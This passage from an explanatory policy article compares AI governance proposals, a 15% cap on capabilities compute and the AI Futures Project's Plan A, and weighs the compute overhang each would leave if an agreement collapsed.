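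Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that the plan, with a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion (a period of very rapid progress driven by AI systems improving AI) by a year. They don't think this would be enough to make AI safe, and they want governments to use the year to agree on something more lasting.

If the agreement ended, the chips would still exist, and companies could move them back to research. A company that raised the share of its compute used for capabilities work from 15% to 64% would have about 4.3 times as much compute for that work, equal to about 11 months of growth at a rate of fivefold a year. This multiple would stay the same however long the agreement lasted, because the cap is a share of a growing total. Under a fixed limit on training compute, the overhang would keep growing throughout the pause.

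Losing revenue from customers might slow the change. The gain in capability would also be smaller than the factor of 4.3 suggests. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) argues that each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so companies that give up much of their compute lose less ground than one might expect. For the same reason, they would gain less when they got it back. The extra chips also couldn't immediately make up for a year of missed experiments.

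A government could also release the chips gradually. An earlier proposal, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), recommends adjusting the required shares as officials measure how capable AI systems have become.

### Building hardware during a longer pause

Larsen and Dean suggest longer-term agreements such as Plan A, also from the AI Futures Project. In this plan, the United States and China would pause software progress around 2030 but keep building data centres, since more computing power could help make AI safer. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) compares this to stopping a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood.

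Under Plan A, the world's computing power would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would otherwise have taken a year would take about two weeks if the agreement collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. Companies would also have to publish new algorithms, including those considered too dangerous to use, so anyone who broke the agreement could immediately use them all.

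Plan A tries to prevent this by making the data centres easy to destroy. The US would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, where China could attack them, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular permission from the other to keep running. Forethought doubts that this threat would be credible. If the US broke the agreement, China could punish it only by losing its own data centres too, so China might prefer to join the race.

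The danger added by the stored hardware depends on the risk without Plan A. If an intelligence explosion would almost certainly kill everyone anyway, making it faster adds little danger. But if a lack of compute would otherwise have prevented one, the extra data centres could cause the explosion the plan was meant to avoid.

Forethought tentatively prefers to start with the opposite policy, in which governments stop the growth of hardware and allow software to improve slowly. This also has drawbacks, because software is easier to steal than a data centre, and getting more capability from the same chips may require models whose reasoning is harder for people to read. But if the policy turned out to be a mistake, governments could still build more data centres later, whereas under Plan A they would have to persuade owners to destroy existing ones.
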